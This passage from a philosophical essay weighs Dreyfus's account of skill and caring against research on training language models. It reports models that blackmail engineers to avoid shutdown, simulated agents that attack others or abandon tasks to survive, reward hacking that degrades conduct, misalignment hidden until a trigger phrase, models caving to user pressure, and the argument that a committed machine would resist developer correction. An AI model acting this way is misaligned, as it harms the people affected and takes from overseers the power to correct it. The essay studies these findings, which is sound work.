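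Dubiński and colleagues then showed that such remedies can hide the problem. GPT-4.1 models trained with the teaching requests gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers reworded the questions to sound as if they also came from someone preparing a class, the rate rose to 7.1 per cent, though in GPT-4o it rose only to 0.3 per cent. They also trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model answered well when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. This way of generalizing is about as odd as that of Dreyfus's imaginary system, which grouped things together if they had some red on them.

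*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) comes closest to testing Dreyfus's distinction between knowing a fact and knowing how to act. Its models learned to collect reward by exploiting flaws in their tasks, and their general conduct then became worse. Instructions that presented the exploits as acceptable prevented nearly all of this decline. The researchers also tried to teach a model beforehand, by training it on documents, to believe that the exploits were acceptable. The model stated this belief and defended it in debate, but its general conduct still became worse after it learned the exploits. A value that a model can state and argue for may therefore have little effect on how it learns.

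### Whether concern would have held

A follower of Dreyfus could say that we should expect these results if nothing matters to the models. A woman who cares about other people does not start recommending bank robbery because her employer has made her write bad code for a month. On this view, the models changed easily because they had only learned to play a decent character and could just as easily play another. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with about 200 harmless examples, which also suggests that neither character was firmly established.

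But comparing the models with an employee is unfair, because training changes a network's connections directly, while an employee can do as she is told and privately disapprove. A closer comparison would be with people whose brains have been altered. For example, some drugs for Parkinson's disease, which act on the brain's reward system, lead a minority of patients to gamble compulsively. The gambling doesn't show that these patients never cared about their families or their savings.

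The size of the effect also varies too much between models for a lack of concern to explain it. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 sets of examples and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They scored each change as a share of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 20 to 60 per cent of answers would score 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for the most susceptible model to 0.079 and 0.001 for the two newest, with no clear relation to model size. The lowest score may only mean that the training method did not reach enough of that model's unusual design. Even without it, the scores differ sevenfold among models that all lack bodies and needs.

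Nobody yet knows what makes a model resistant to bad examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that giving a model more text about well-behaved AI at the start of training made it behave better, but did not protect it from bad examples later. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds the whole effect brittle. Its models seemed to recover almost at once when given good examples, but the researchers found that this was largely due to differences in answer length.

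These results count against Dreyfus's view that a machine must have human needs before it can learn anything about what matters to people. They also support his doubts about designers, though in a form he did not foresee. He thought nobody could write a reward rule for ordinary life. People's judgements can now replace the rule, but a developer still cannot tell from the examples or the reward what a model will learn from them. The models that learned from teaching requests passed the standard test, and their fault appeared only when someone thought to mention a class.

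## Moral skill and learning from cases

Children also learn how to behave from examples and correction. In papers of 1990 and 1991, the Dreyfus brothers argued that children gain a skill this way, like driving or chess, and that people who have mastered it seldom need principles. In *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1991), the brothers point out that most decent behaviour involves no judgement or choice. Someone notices that a guest is embarrassed and changes the subject, or sees a child in danger and grabs the child's hand. They took these examples from the philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum, who had described them well but built his account of morality on deliberate decisions.

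### Kohlberg, Habermas and Gilligan

Dreyfus became interested in the subject when he heard the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas tell a discussion group at Berkeley that men were morally more mature than women. He recalled this in an interview with Shields, Dorn and colleagues (1996), *Becoming Skilled in Doing What's Appropriate*. Habermas was relying on the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who asked people about moral dilemmas and graded the reasons they gave. Kohlberg distinguished three levels, each with two stages:

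- At the *preconventional* level, people try to get what they need and avoid punishment.
- At the *conventional* level, they copy how most people behave, and later follow fixed rules to preserve the social order.
- At the *postconventional* level, they come to base their decisions on universal ethical principles.

Habermas added a seventh stage, at which people act on principles for reaching rational agreement through dialogue. He took Kohlberg's results as evidence that detached moral reasoning grows out of everyday moral responses and is superior to them.

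In one of Kohlberg's dilemmas, a man called Heinz cannot afford a drug that would save his wife's life and has to decide whether to steal it. On Kohlberg's scale, the most mature answer was that he should, because the right to life is more basic than the right to property. *In a Different Voice* (1982), by the psychologist Carol Gilligan, describes a different kind of answer from an eleven-year-old called Amy. She thought Heinz should neither steal the drug nor let his wife die. If he went to prison, she said, his wife might fall ill again with nobody to help her, so he and the druggist should talk it over. Such answers scored low on Kohlberg's scale, but Gilligan thought Amy was reasoning well, from care for the people involved rather than from principles.

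The brothers sided with Gilligan, but where she had tried to state the principle behind Amy's answer, they thought no principle lies behind a skilled moral response, just as no rule explains a master's chess move. Dreyfus thought that people who justify everything they do by principles looked like beginners. The brothers challenged Habermas to explain why moral skill should develop differently from every other skill.

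Their case does not depend on a difference between men and women in moral reasoning. Lawrence Walker reviewed the research in 1984 and found that most studies using Kohlberg's method showed no such difference. Amy is also an odd choice of expert, since an eleven-year-old has had little time to learn from experience.

### From "never lie" to the fitting response

The brothers' example, which they call greatly oversimplified, begins with a child who has learned the rule "never lie". A killer comes to the door and asks where the child's friend is. Kant notoriously held that one must not lie even then, and the child tells the truth. After the friend's death, the child feels guilt and regret and adopts the more flexible maxim of never lying except when the truth might seriously hurt someone. That maxim also leads to regret in some situations. With enough experience, the child becomes an adult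 who lies or tells the truth as the situation requires, without consulting the rule or the maxim.

In this story, the child learns from guilt as a chess player learns from losing. But the child feels guilty only because the friend's life already matters to the child. Experience teaches the child when to lie, but not that the friend's death is bad. The brothers accept something like this when they say that a learner needs a talent for seeing the same similarities between situations that moral experts see, and a sensibility that produces satisfaction and regret at the right things.

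They also accept that experts sometimes need to deliberate. An expert torn between two responses delays and looks for more information until one clearly fits. Even an expert who feels sure may have *tunnel vision*, in which a series of sensible steps has led to a wrong view of the situation. The remedy is to go back over those steps, look at details that seemed unimportant, and talk to people who have reached other conclusions. Experts fall back on principles only when a situation is unlike anything they have met, such as deciding whom to put out of an overcrowded lifeboat, and the brothers expect the results to be crude.

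### Correction without a score

One objection to treating ethics as a skill is that moral learners don't get the clear feedback that a chess player gets from winning or losing, or a driver gets from skidding on a bend taken too fast. Wright also considers this objection in *Is Ethics a Skill?* The Dreyfus brothers reply that success in ethics means doing what accepted moral experts do and approve of. They admit that this is circular but, following Aristotle, think the circularity is harmless.

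Dreyfus supported this with a study in which people watched videos of paramedics giving resuscitation. Only expert viewers could pick out the expert paramedics. Competent viewers chose competent paramedics, because those paramedics followed the same rules they did. But the researchers could check the viewers' answers only because they knew independently which paramedics were experts, and Dreyfus said that ethics has no such outside check. A circle of slave owners could therefore pass his test by approving of one another's conduct and feeling no regret.

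Some outside evidence does exist. Dreyfus gave the example of asking a patient's family how they feel about the decision five years after a doctor switched off life support. Such feedback is slow, and as his interviewers pointed out, nobody can ask the patient.

### Experts with prejudices

The philosophers Evan Selinger and Robert Crease object in *Dreyfus on expertise* (2002) that Dreyfus assumes experts lose their prejudices and ideologies in training. In his account, society can endanger experts, but the reverse never seems to happen.

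His interviewers had already raised a case of this kind. Some disabled people believe that medical schools teach doctors to undervalue disabled lives. Dreyfus blamed a style of medicine in which doctors weigh the worth of a life against the cost of equipment, and thought that people who lived with patients in a caring way would decide more humanely. That may be true of some doctors, but prejudice can shape intuitions as easily as calculations. In a 2021 survey of American doctors by Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues, 82 per cent said that people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than others, although many disabled people rate their own lives as good. A young doctor who learns from the approval of such colleagues will not regret sharing their mistaken view.

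Talking to people who disagree would help only if some of them had not been through the same training. The interviewers mentioned disabled protesters in Denver who moved onto the steps of buses. This disrupted the service until the city dealt with their lack of access. The protesters corrected the experts without being experts in running buses. Dreyfus found the example plausible, but it does not fit well with his view that only experts can judge experts.

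### Reasons owed to others

Moral decisions affect other people, who may demand a justification. Dreyfus imagined a doctor who, when asked why he turned off a life-support machine, can say only that he has done it often, has sometimes regretted it, and now knows when to do it. Dreyfus admitted that this "makes you feel rather creepy", but he preferred such a doctor to anyone working from a checklist. He recalled that leukaemia doctors had applauded when he told them that people who can explain how they got an answer don't really understand it.

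The patient's family could reasonably ask whether the doctor's decision is defensible, which is a separate question from how the doctor reached it. A judge may see at once who should win a case but still has to write an opinion that other people can check and appeal against. The Dreyfus brothers concede much of this in their 1991 paper. They write that people need universal principles to justify an act as right, and that it is legitimate to question whether a community's customs are just. They deny only that acting on principles is a higher stage of the same development that produces skilled response. Habermas could accept that and keep most of his ethics.

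The brothers also accept that two experts with different histories may respond differently to identical situations. They think the most one can ask is that each understand and appreciate the other's decision. That standard is enough for two friends giving advice, but in a hospital with one kidney machine it would let a patient's life depend on which doctor was on duty. A principle for treating like cases alike is worth having there, even if it is cruder than either doctor's judgement.

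### What developers write down

If values are skills, a machine should learn more from judged cases and correction than from stated principles. Developers now use both. OpenAI publishes a *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, mostly as rules and defaults illustrated with example conversations. It has also trained some models to reason about its written policies, a method it calls *deliberative alignment*. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, describe how this works:

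1. A model receives a request together with the relevant policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers.
2. Another model grades the reasoning and the answer, and the developer discards the poor ones.
3. The developer trains the model on the remaining examples with the policy text taken out, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

Such a model resembles the brothers' competent performer, who picks the right maxim and works out what follows. Anthropic aims at something closer to their expert. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say they generally prefer good values and judgement to strict rules, and compare Claude to an experienced professional trusted to work without a checklist. They worry that if Claude is trained to follow a rigid rule, such as recommending professional help in every emotional conversation even when this does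 not help the person, it may come to see itself as caring more about covering itself than about the user.

Askell and colleagues keep a few absolute prohibitions, and they grant that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. These advantages matter more for a model than for a doctor, because one model repeats its mistakes with millions of people. They also differ from Dreyfus about explanation. They give reasons at length and want Claude to understand its situation so well that it could "construct any rules we might come up with itself", which Dreyfus thought real experts could not do.

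### Cases against rules

Jin and colleagues compared the two kinds of teaching by training small open models on 500 harmful requests with reasoning and answers. In one version the reasoning cited a detailed safety code, and in the other it drew on a very short code and some illustrative cases. They then attacked the models with a program that keeps rewording a harmful request to try to make the model comply. Against Llama-3-8B, the attack succeeded 44 per cent of the time before this training, 38 per cent after training with the detailed code, and 30 per cent after training with cases. The difference was much smaller in a second model, where the attack succeeded 80 per cent of the time after training with the detailed code and 79 per cent after training with cases. The models trained with cases also gave more helpful answers to harmless requests than those trained with the detailed code.

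Jin and colleagues think that a long code makes a model match requests against a list. Such a model misses dangers that are not on the list, and may refuse to discuss how to "eliminate" jobs at a company because the word sounds violent. Dreyfus would have predicted both mistakes. But the models that learned from cases were also given a short principle, so the experiment does not show that cases alone are enough.

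In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that examples of good behaviour often aren't enough to teach a model to behave well. They wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in staged dilemmas. In one, a model about to be shut down learns of an engineer's affair and can blackmail him. They trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenes in which an assistant resists temptation, but misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the scenes also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

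A much smaller set of examples worked equally well, although the situations were quite different: a user faced the dilemma, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The quality of the advice was crucial. Misconduct rose to 19 per cent when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. These results count against the idea that a learner needs only to see what experts do. They fit better with Montero's view that skilled people's explanations are worth having.

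An experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* suggests why explanations help. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on identical conversations in which an assistant expressed tastes such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these tastes to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Since the conversations were the same, the documents must have determined what each copy learned from them.

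Dreyfus made the same point about generalisation when he argued that any set of examples fits many rules. The brothers' moral learner overcomes this problem through a talent for seeing what experts see. In this experiment, a written explanation served the same purpose. Li and colleagues also tested two larger models in dilemmas like Anthropic's. Having the models read about the intended values and then training them on examples cut misconduct from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in the other, and neither step came close by itself. Training on examples with written-out reasoning, in the style of deliberative alignment, left misconduct at 48 and 14 per cent, though with far more examples this method did as well in one of the models.

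Li and colleagues also took five rules and either explained the values behind them or split them into many more detailed rules. Both changes improved behaviour by similar amounts. But models that had learned the bare rules sometimes twisted them to justify harm, and explanations prevented this better than extra rules did. In one model, this twisting of the rules fell from 20 per cent of cases to 12 per cent with the extra rules and 2 per cent with the explanations. Wittgenstein's point that a rule does not determine how it should be applied seems to hold for language models too, and knowing what a rule is for helps them to apply it.

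### What the brothers would find missing

A network trained on cases does not look up a rule when it answers, any more than a grandmaster does. Some models write out their reasoning first, but training also shapes which considerations appear in it and how much weight they get. So far, this matches the Dreyfus brothers' account of experts, and they could not object that the machine is following a hidden list of rules.

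The Dreyfus brothers would object to how a language model learns. In their account, experts care how their actions turn out and regret the bad results. The people or programs that score a language model's answers usually never see what happens next. If the model advises a family about life support, its training will not include how they feel five years later. Developers could supply some of this by following up on conversations, but the model would still receive the family's regret as information, and the brothers think the learner has to feel the regret.

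Dreyfus said in an interview that psychopaths never learn anything in ethics, because they feel no remorse. He seems to be wrong about their moral knowledge. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked prisoners to sort acts into those that are wrong in themselves and those that are wrong only because of a rule. Prisoners with more psychopathic traits did about as well overall as the others. Many psychopaths lack the motive to act on what they know.

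A model can fail in the same way. Models that chose blackmail in Anthropic's test often recognised the problem first. One wrote that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", but went ahead because being shut down would stop it from pursuing its assigned goal. Training on well-explained cases made such choices rare, and that training did not depend on the model feeling remorse.

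## Agents with needs of their own

A learner can feel remorse only if it already wants something to go well. In 2007 Dreyfus argued that people have to add significance to a neural network's inputs from outside, because the network "is not seeking anything". A hungry rabbit, by contrast, is looking for food before it smells any. Dreyfus believed that Walter Freeman, a neurobiologist at Berkeley, had worked out how a rabbit's brain turns meaningless chemicals into the smell of something to eat. If Freeman was right, engineers might be able to copy the process.

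### How a rabbit recognises a smell

Freeman (1991), in *The Physiology of Perception*, describes experiments in which his group placed a grid of 60 to 64 electrodes on an animal's olfactory bulb, a part of the brain that receives signals from the nose. They trained the animals, often rabbits, to recognise several smells and to lick or chew in expectation of water or food. Air swirls unpredictably inside the nose, so each sniff of the same smell excites a different few of the receptors. Yet the rabbit recognises the smell at once. Freeman explains this as follows:

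1. Hunger, thirst, sexual arousal or a threat makes neurons in the bulb more sensitive, so the same input produces a larger response.
2. The hungry rabbit sniffs about. When a smell leads to food, the reward strengthens the connections between neurons in the bulb that were active together.
3. At a later sniff, the smell reaches only some of the receptors. These excite some of the connected neurons, which excite the others, and activity spreads across the whole bulb.
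4. For a fraction of a second the bulb settles into a pattern, with strong activity in some places and weak activity in others. Each learned smell has its own pattern.
5. The rabbit breathes out, the pattern disappears, and the bulb is ready for the next sniff.

An *attractor* is a state that a system tends to settle into. Dreyfus compares it to the bottom of a container, which a ball reaches wherever it starts. A trained olfactory bulb has several attractors, and the smell determines which one its activity settles into. Skarda and Freeman (1987) argue that there is one for each smell an animal has learned to distinguish. In their view, all the attractors appear together when a motivated animal breathes in, so its brain does not have to search through a store of memories. An unfamiliar smell leads to none of them, so the activity stays disorderly, and the animal can register the smell as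 new just as quickly as it recognises an old one. If reward keeps following the new smell, a new attractor forms.

Two of Freeman's findings mattered most to Dreyfus. First, when the researchers changed the reward that went with a smell, the pattern for that smell changed strikingly, though the chemical was the same. The pattern therefore depends on what the smell means to the animal. Freeman's example is the scent of a fox, which may remind a dog of a meal and a rabbit of being chased. Second, when an animal learned a new smell, the patterns for all the other smells shifted, whereas the files in a computer don't change when someone saves a new one.

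### What the model explains

Dreyfus saw this as a physical basis for Merleau-Ponty's intentional arc, the loop by which past experience changes how things look. The rabbit's brain goes straight into a state that readies it to eat a carrot or, on another occasion, to carry it off, without first identifying the carrot and then looking up what carrots are for. Dreyfus also thought the model might explain how people notice that something outside their current task has become relevant. The rabbit's attractors collapse with every breath, so its brain never gets stuck in one, and he supposed something similar happens whenever a person's attention shifts. He concluded that the frame problem no longer looked unsolvable.

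Going from a few trained smells to human judgments of relevance is a large step. On Freeman's account, a rabbit registers something new as new and learns what it means from later rewards. But Dreyfus's racing handicapper sees that a jockey's quarrel matters the first time he hears of one. The model explains how a brain responds quickly to what has mattered before, but it explains much less about how a person recognizes the relevance of a kind of fact that has never mattered before, which was the harder part of the relevance problem.

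The evidence is also less firm than Dreyfus's summary suggests. Freeman's group recorded the patterns but inferred the groups of connected neurons, which he calls hypothetical. Skarda and Freeman admit that the validity of their model depends on whether certain cells in the outer layer of the bulb excite their neighbours, and they cite evidence on both sides. Barnden (1987), in *Chaos, symbols, and connectionism*, found this research interesting but was not convinced that it seriously threatened the view of the brain as a digital computer.

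It is also unclear whether Freeman's patterns are an alternative to representations. In *A Physiological Hypothesis of Perception*, Freeman (1981) wrote that the brain makes "representations of the outside world" in brief bursts of energy. He later preferred to say that the patterns express significance. But suppose a smell has always meant food and the experimenters stop providing any. At the next sniff, the old pattern prepares the rabbit for a meal that will not come, so the pattern seems to represent something incorrectly. It disappears when the rabbit breathes out, so it lacks the third mark of a representation, use in the absence of the thing represented. This makes it similar to *the-bee-I-am-chasing* in Agre and Chapman's program. Freeman also thought that brains form expectations about what they are going to sense, but Dreyfus dismissed this part of the theory in a note as bad phenomenology.

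Leidlmair (2008), in *Heideggerian AI*, objects that Dreyfus's rejection of all representation leaves no explanation of how people learn facts in addition to skills. A rabbit can eat carrots without knowing that they grow from seed, but a gardener needs to know such facts.

### A robot dog and a Mars rover

Engineers built robots based on Freeman's model. In *SODAS*, Kozma describes a project that Freeman helped lead and NASA funded from 2001 to 2004. The full design had separate units for perceiving the surroundings, navigating, and monitoring the robot's own condition, such as its battery charge. Kozma thought such a system could have states like desire, fear and hunger, though not consciousness. In a simulated Martian landscape, a trained agent reached its goal in about a tenth of the steps that random exploration took. A Sony robot dog named Emma learned to find its way around obstacles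 in a small area with coloured balls as landmarks.

In *Intentional Control for Planetary Rover SRR2K*, Kozma, Huntsberger and colleagues went on to test a seven-kilogram rover on sand and rocks at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The rover moved forward 25 centimetres at a time. If it drove onto a rock and began to shake, it received a punishment signal, backed up 50 centimetres and turned away. If it came closer to its goal, it received a reward signal. The researchers hoped it would learn to connect the sight of a rock with the shaking that followed, and steer round the next one. They ran 32 experiments and spent about half their effort on calibration and software. The rover did learn to avoid rocks, though they call its performance "not yet flawless". In one test it steered well for some twenty moves, hit a large rock, and then reached the goal.

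Dreyfus's complaint about networks applies to this rover too. Kozma and colleagues, who include Freeman, write that nobody can implant purposes in an agent from outside. Yet their rover pursued "the goals selected by its trainer", and shaking counted as bad because they had decided it should. For simplicity, they had replaced the unit for the robot's own condition with a plain reward signal. The battery lasted about six hours and the runs took an hour at most, so the rover never had to look for power. Dreyfus had also praised Freeman for showing how to do without an internal model, but Kozma and colleagues write that the network creates "an internal model of its environment" and uses it to guide the robot.

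### The body Dreyfus asked for

Dreyfus did not think better engineering of this sort would be enough. A rabbit's attractors form around what satisfies a rabbit, so he listed a human-like body, needs and cultural background among the things a machine would have to model. Without them, he thought, the wrong things would be significant to it.

The argument assumes that a system can learn what is significant to people only if the same things are significant to the system. Language models, which have no body, have made that hard to believe. They don't refute Dreyfus's other claim, that nothing matters *to* such a machine, but that claim does not support so long a list of requirements. Water matters to a thirsty rabbit, which has neither a human body nor a human upbringing. Dreyfus noted that his paper was about the kind of significance people share with animals, and that he was leaving aside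 the kind that depends on how people understand themselves. Someone who only wanted to build a machine to which something mattered could therefore start by giving it hunger.

### Reward as relief from a need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked out the mathematics of such a start. *Homeostasis* is the process by which a body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other conditions within narrow limits. Each condition has an ideal level, its *set point*. Keramati and Gutkin define an animal's *drive* as the distance of its whole body from the set points:

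D = (|s<sub>1</sub> − h<sub>1</sub>|<sup>n</sup> + |s<sub>2</sub> − h<sub>2</sub>|<sup>n</sup> + …)<sup>1/m</sup>

Here each *h* is the current level of some condition, *s* is its set point, and *n* and *m* determine how steeply the drive grows. The animal's reward for an action is the drive before the action minus the drive after it.

The same meal can be good for a hungry animal and bad for a full one. Suppose an animal has one need, energy, with a set point of 10, that *n* and *m* are both 1, and that a meal adds 4 units. If the animal's energy is at 4, the meal raises it to 8, so the drive falls from 6 to 2 and the reward is 4. If its energy is already at 9, the meal raises it to 13, so the drive rises from 1 to 3 and the reward is −2.

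With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive for a single need is the square of the distance, and hunger also makes food more rewarding. The reward from a snack of 2 units is then 36 − 16 = 20 for an animal that is 6 units short, but only 9 − 1 = 8 for one that is 3 units short. The reward also depends on other needs. If the second animal is also 6 units short of water, the snack lowers its drive from the square root of 3<sup>4</sup> + 6<sup>4</sup>, or about 37.1, to about 36.0. The reward is now only 1.1, because thirst accounts for most of the animal's drive. In this small way, the animal's needs determine what is relevant to it, as Dreyfus said needs do.

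Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an agent which seeks this kind of reward will look after its body if it counts later rewards less than earlier ones. Suppose two animals are 6 units short of energy. One eats at once and stays at its set point, for a reward of 6. The other first lets its shortage grow to 9, for a reward of −3, and then eats enough to reach the set point, for a reward of 9. Both totals are 6, although the second animal came closer to starving. If a reward's weight falls to nine-tenths with each step of delay, the second total drops to −3 + 8.1 = 5.1, and eating at once is better.

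Such an agent can also act before it lacks anything. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals received an injection of alcohol each day after a signal. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, which showed that they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Simulated agents learned to do the same, because warming up early kept them closer to the set point.

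In later research, *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies the theory to the appetite for salt, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) applies it to eating over long periods.

The theory improves on the reward rules that Dreyfus criticised in 1992. Nobody has to specify how satisfying each action is in each situation, because a few set points and the state of the body determine it. But somebody still chooses a machine's set points. If a programmer changed the ideal energy level from 10 to 100, the agent would eat ten times as much and nothing would break. By contrast, an animal's set point for temperature is limited by the temperatures it can survive.

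### Machines that can break

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots that would have to keep themselves within certain limits to go on working. Engineers usually make robots tough enough that they don't have to respond to most of what happens to them. Man and Damasio suggested making them instead from soft materials full of sensors, which could register a tear or too much pressure anywhere on their bodies. They thought that such a robot might develop an equivalent of feelings, and with them a reason of its own to prefer one action to another.

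In 2022 they and Hartmut Neven tried a version of the idea in software. Their neural network sorted pictures of handwritten digits or clothes. The pictures it received and how it classified them affected how fast its connections could change, so a mistake could damage its ability to learn. The researchers then kept changing which label belonged to which kind of picture. The vulnerable network adapted better than an ordinary one, and its advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest. Dreyfus thought this kind of change, like the 1973 oil crisis, would defeat a trained network. But the researchers had decided which pictures were good for the network. The result may also show only that adjusting the speed of learning helps when conditions change, which would be true whether or not anything mattered to the network.

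A critic can object that a simulated need is not a real need, just as a simulated storm is not wet. Dreyfus could not easily make this objection, because he asked only for a program containing a *model* of a human body. If a simulated body could make things significant to a program in the way they are to humans, simulated hunger could presumably make them significant in a simpler way. Philosophers who think that things can matter only to living beings can make the objection more consistently.

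### Living things and what they stand to lose

These philosophers call their view *enactivism*. They start from the fact that a living thing has to keep rebuilding itself. A bacterium, for example, swims towards sugar and uses it to replace its parts, including the membrane that separates it from the water. Sugar is food only in relation to something that would fall apart without it. Enactivists conclude that nothing can matter to a system that does not maintain itself in this way.

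In 2005 the enactivist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that self-maintenance is not enough. It separates only being alive from being dead, whereas things can go better or worse for an animal long before it dies. The animal must also be able to detect that it is moving towards danger and act to avoid it. In 2009 Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke turned these ideas into two requirements for AI. An artificial agent must produce and maintain itself as a distinct thing, and it must regulate how it interacts with its surroundings according to what it needs to continue existing.

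Di Paolo knew from his own experiments how far robots were from this. In 2000 he described simulated robots that steered towards lights. The connections in their networks changed only when the activity of a neuron left a certain range. When he swapped a robot's left and right sensors, it turned away from the light at first, but later it often began to approach lights again, although it had never met this problem before. The light did nothing for the robot, even though the robot looked as if it was trying to get back to it. An artificial selection process had linked keeping neurons within their range to approaching lights, and could just as well have linked it to avoiding them.

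The same test excludes Keramati and Gutkin's agents, whose energy is a number that a programmer can reset. It probably excludes the Mars rover too, since an hour on the charger can fully restore a rover with a flat battery. Man and Damasio's soft robots come closer to passing, but they would not make their own materials.

Enactivists have a good explanation of why a bacterium's set points are not arbitrary, but it is less clear that they have explained caring. A bacterium is always at risk of falling apart, yet few people think that it cares about sugar as a woman cares about her friend. People also care about many things that do nothing to keep them alive. A hunger striker may starve for prisoners she has never met. Enactivists can answer that people also keep up habits, relationships and an idea of who they are, which would disappear if nobody kept them up. Di Paolo himself suggested that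 a robot might have habits that sustain themselves. But if habits can be enough, a machine may not need a metabolism to have something at stake, and it becomes harder to explain why only living things could.

### Haugeland on commitment

John Haugeland, who gave good old-fashioned AI its name, wrote in 1979 that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". In later essays he explained caring in terms of commitment rather than survival. A chess player who sees a rook move diagonally has to insist that something has gone wrong, because there is no game unless the players hold each other and themselves to the rules. Scientists have more to lose. When a measurement contradicts a law, a physicist checks the equipment and repeats the experiment. If the contradiction persists, she may have to give up a theory on which she has built her career. Haugeland thought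 that only someone prepared to take that risk really cares whether the theory is true.

A chess program also rejects a diagonal rook move, but Haugeland thinks it isn't committed to anything, because it has nothing to lose and has taken no stand. A rabbit doesn't meet his standard for commitment either. If he is right, Freeman's model could give a machine something like an appetite but not an interest in getting things right.

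Haugeland's account explains the hunger striker better than enactivism does, since people can keep a commitment even when it kills them. It is less helpful to an engineer, because Haugeland did not explain how a creature without commitments acquires its first one, and the outward signs of commitment are easy to imitate. A language model may recheck a calculation and withdraw its answer, as a committed mathematician would. But some models have withdrawn correct answers merely because a user insisted the answers were wrong.

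Commitment would also bring a danger. A physicist who cares about the truth refuses to change her results when her employer asks. A machine that cared as much about its standards would have a reason to resist its developers when they tried to correct those standards, and it would resist just as firmly if the standards were mistaken.

### Why needs do not lead to kindness

Needs create a more immediate problem for machines meant to learn human values, because an agent whose reward is relief from its own needs has a reason to serve itself. Suppose a household robot is 6 units short of the energy it needs. It can recharge, which restores 4 units, or carry a sick man upstairs, which uses 2. With *n* and *m* both equal to 1, recharging has a reward of 4 and helping has a reward of −2. The man's discomfort is not part of the calculation. His family could give the robot electricity for helping,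 but it would then be working for the electricity and would stop if it found an easier supply.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a machine makes a woman's coffee because only her preferences count, so it faces no conflict between her preferences and needs of its own. It still has some reason to stay in working order because, as Stuart Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. But it has no reason to keep running once the woman is better off without it, whereas a robot that needs to survive for its own sake does.

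Making the machine's needs more human would not remove the problem. People share the same needs and still fight over food and land. If engineers could build the human-like body that Dreyfus asked for, the machine might both understand very well why a man wants the last seat in a lifeboat and want that seat for itself.

A 2025 experiment shows something similar in language models, which have no needs. Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami had models control characters in a simulated world, where each character used up energy and died when it ran out. The researchers did not tell the models to survive. The characters often shared food and reproduced when it was plentiful, but when it was very scarce, the strongest models attacked other characters in more than 80 per cent of cases. In another test, the models were told to fetch treasure from beyond a zone of deadly poison. Many gave up the task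 to stay alive, and the share that obeyed fell from 100 per cent to as little as 33 per cent.

The models probably did this because they had learned from text how starving people behave. So a developer cannot avoid the conflict simply by leaving needs out. But these models had only a description of a need, and describing the situation differently might change what they do. An agent that had learned from the start to keep itself alive would have that motive in every situation.

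Set points are still attractive for safety because an agent that has enough of something stops trying to get more. Language models do not reliably stop, however, when the set point exists only in their instructions. In tests that Roland Pihlakas and colleagues described in 2025, models had to keep a quantity near a target over many steps. They often did so for a while, then began to maximize it. This suggests that reading about a limit is different from having one, as Dreyfus would have expected, though the failure could also come from a fault in how models handle long tasks.

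Man and Damasio expected that people might fear robots with feelings, and suggested giving the robots two rules: to feel good and to feel empathy. In 2024, Naoto Yoshida and Man tested the second rule on simulated agents that learned to maintain their own energy. In one version, an agent could observe its partner's condition. In another, the partner's poor condition also worsened the agent's own. Agents helped their partners only in the second version. Similarly, knowing about another person's need is not enough to make many psychopaths help.

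Suppose the household robot has such a link to the sick man, whose discomfort is 8 and would end if the robot carried him upstairs. If half of his discomfort counts as the robot's own, helping is worth 4 − 2 = 2, and the robot still recharges first. If all of it counts, helping is worth 8 − 2 = 6, and the robot carries him. The designer therefore has to choose this weight and how the robot detects discomfort, as well as the set points. A robot that acts to reduce the discomfort it detects could do so by sedating the man or staying out of his room. People avoid others' suffering in such ways too, but most can also want a friend to be well even when they will never find out whether the friend is.

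Animals evolved care for others separately from hunger. A mother rabbit visits her nest about once a day and feeds her young for a few minutes, using up some of her own reserves. Natural selection produced that behaviour because it helped offspring survive, not because it satisfied the mother's hunger. A machine with needs like a rabbit's would seek something, but its designers would still have to work out how to make it seek anything on our behalf.

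## What an account of values without representations must explain

Suppose engineers wanted a machine that seeks what is good for people but has no list, score or inner picture of what is good. Dreyfus made this sound possible when he described skilled people responding to what matters without representing it. He never worked the idea out for values, and anyone who tries has six things to explain:

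- what it is for the machine to have a goal;
- how it could be wrong about what is good;
- how it could value what is absent or abstract, such as a promise;
- how it would settle conflicts between values, and change its values for the better;
- how it would get its values from people;
- how anyone could check which values it has.

Someone who accepts representations can answer most of these quickly by saying that the agent has an inner state that stands for what is good, can be wrong about it, and is available when the good thing is absent. Without such states, each item needs a different answer.

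### A steam engine that keeps its speed

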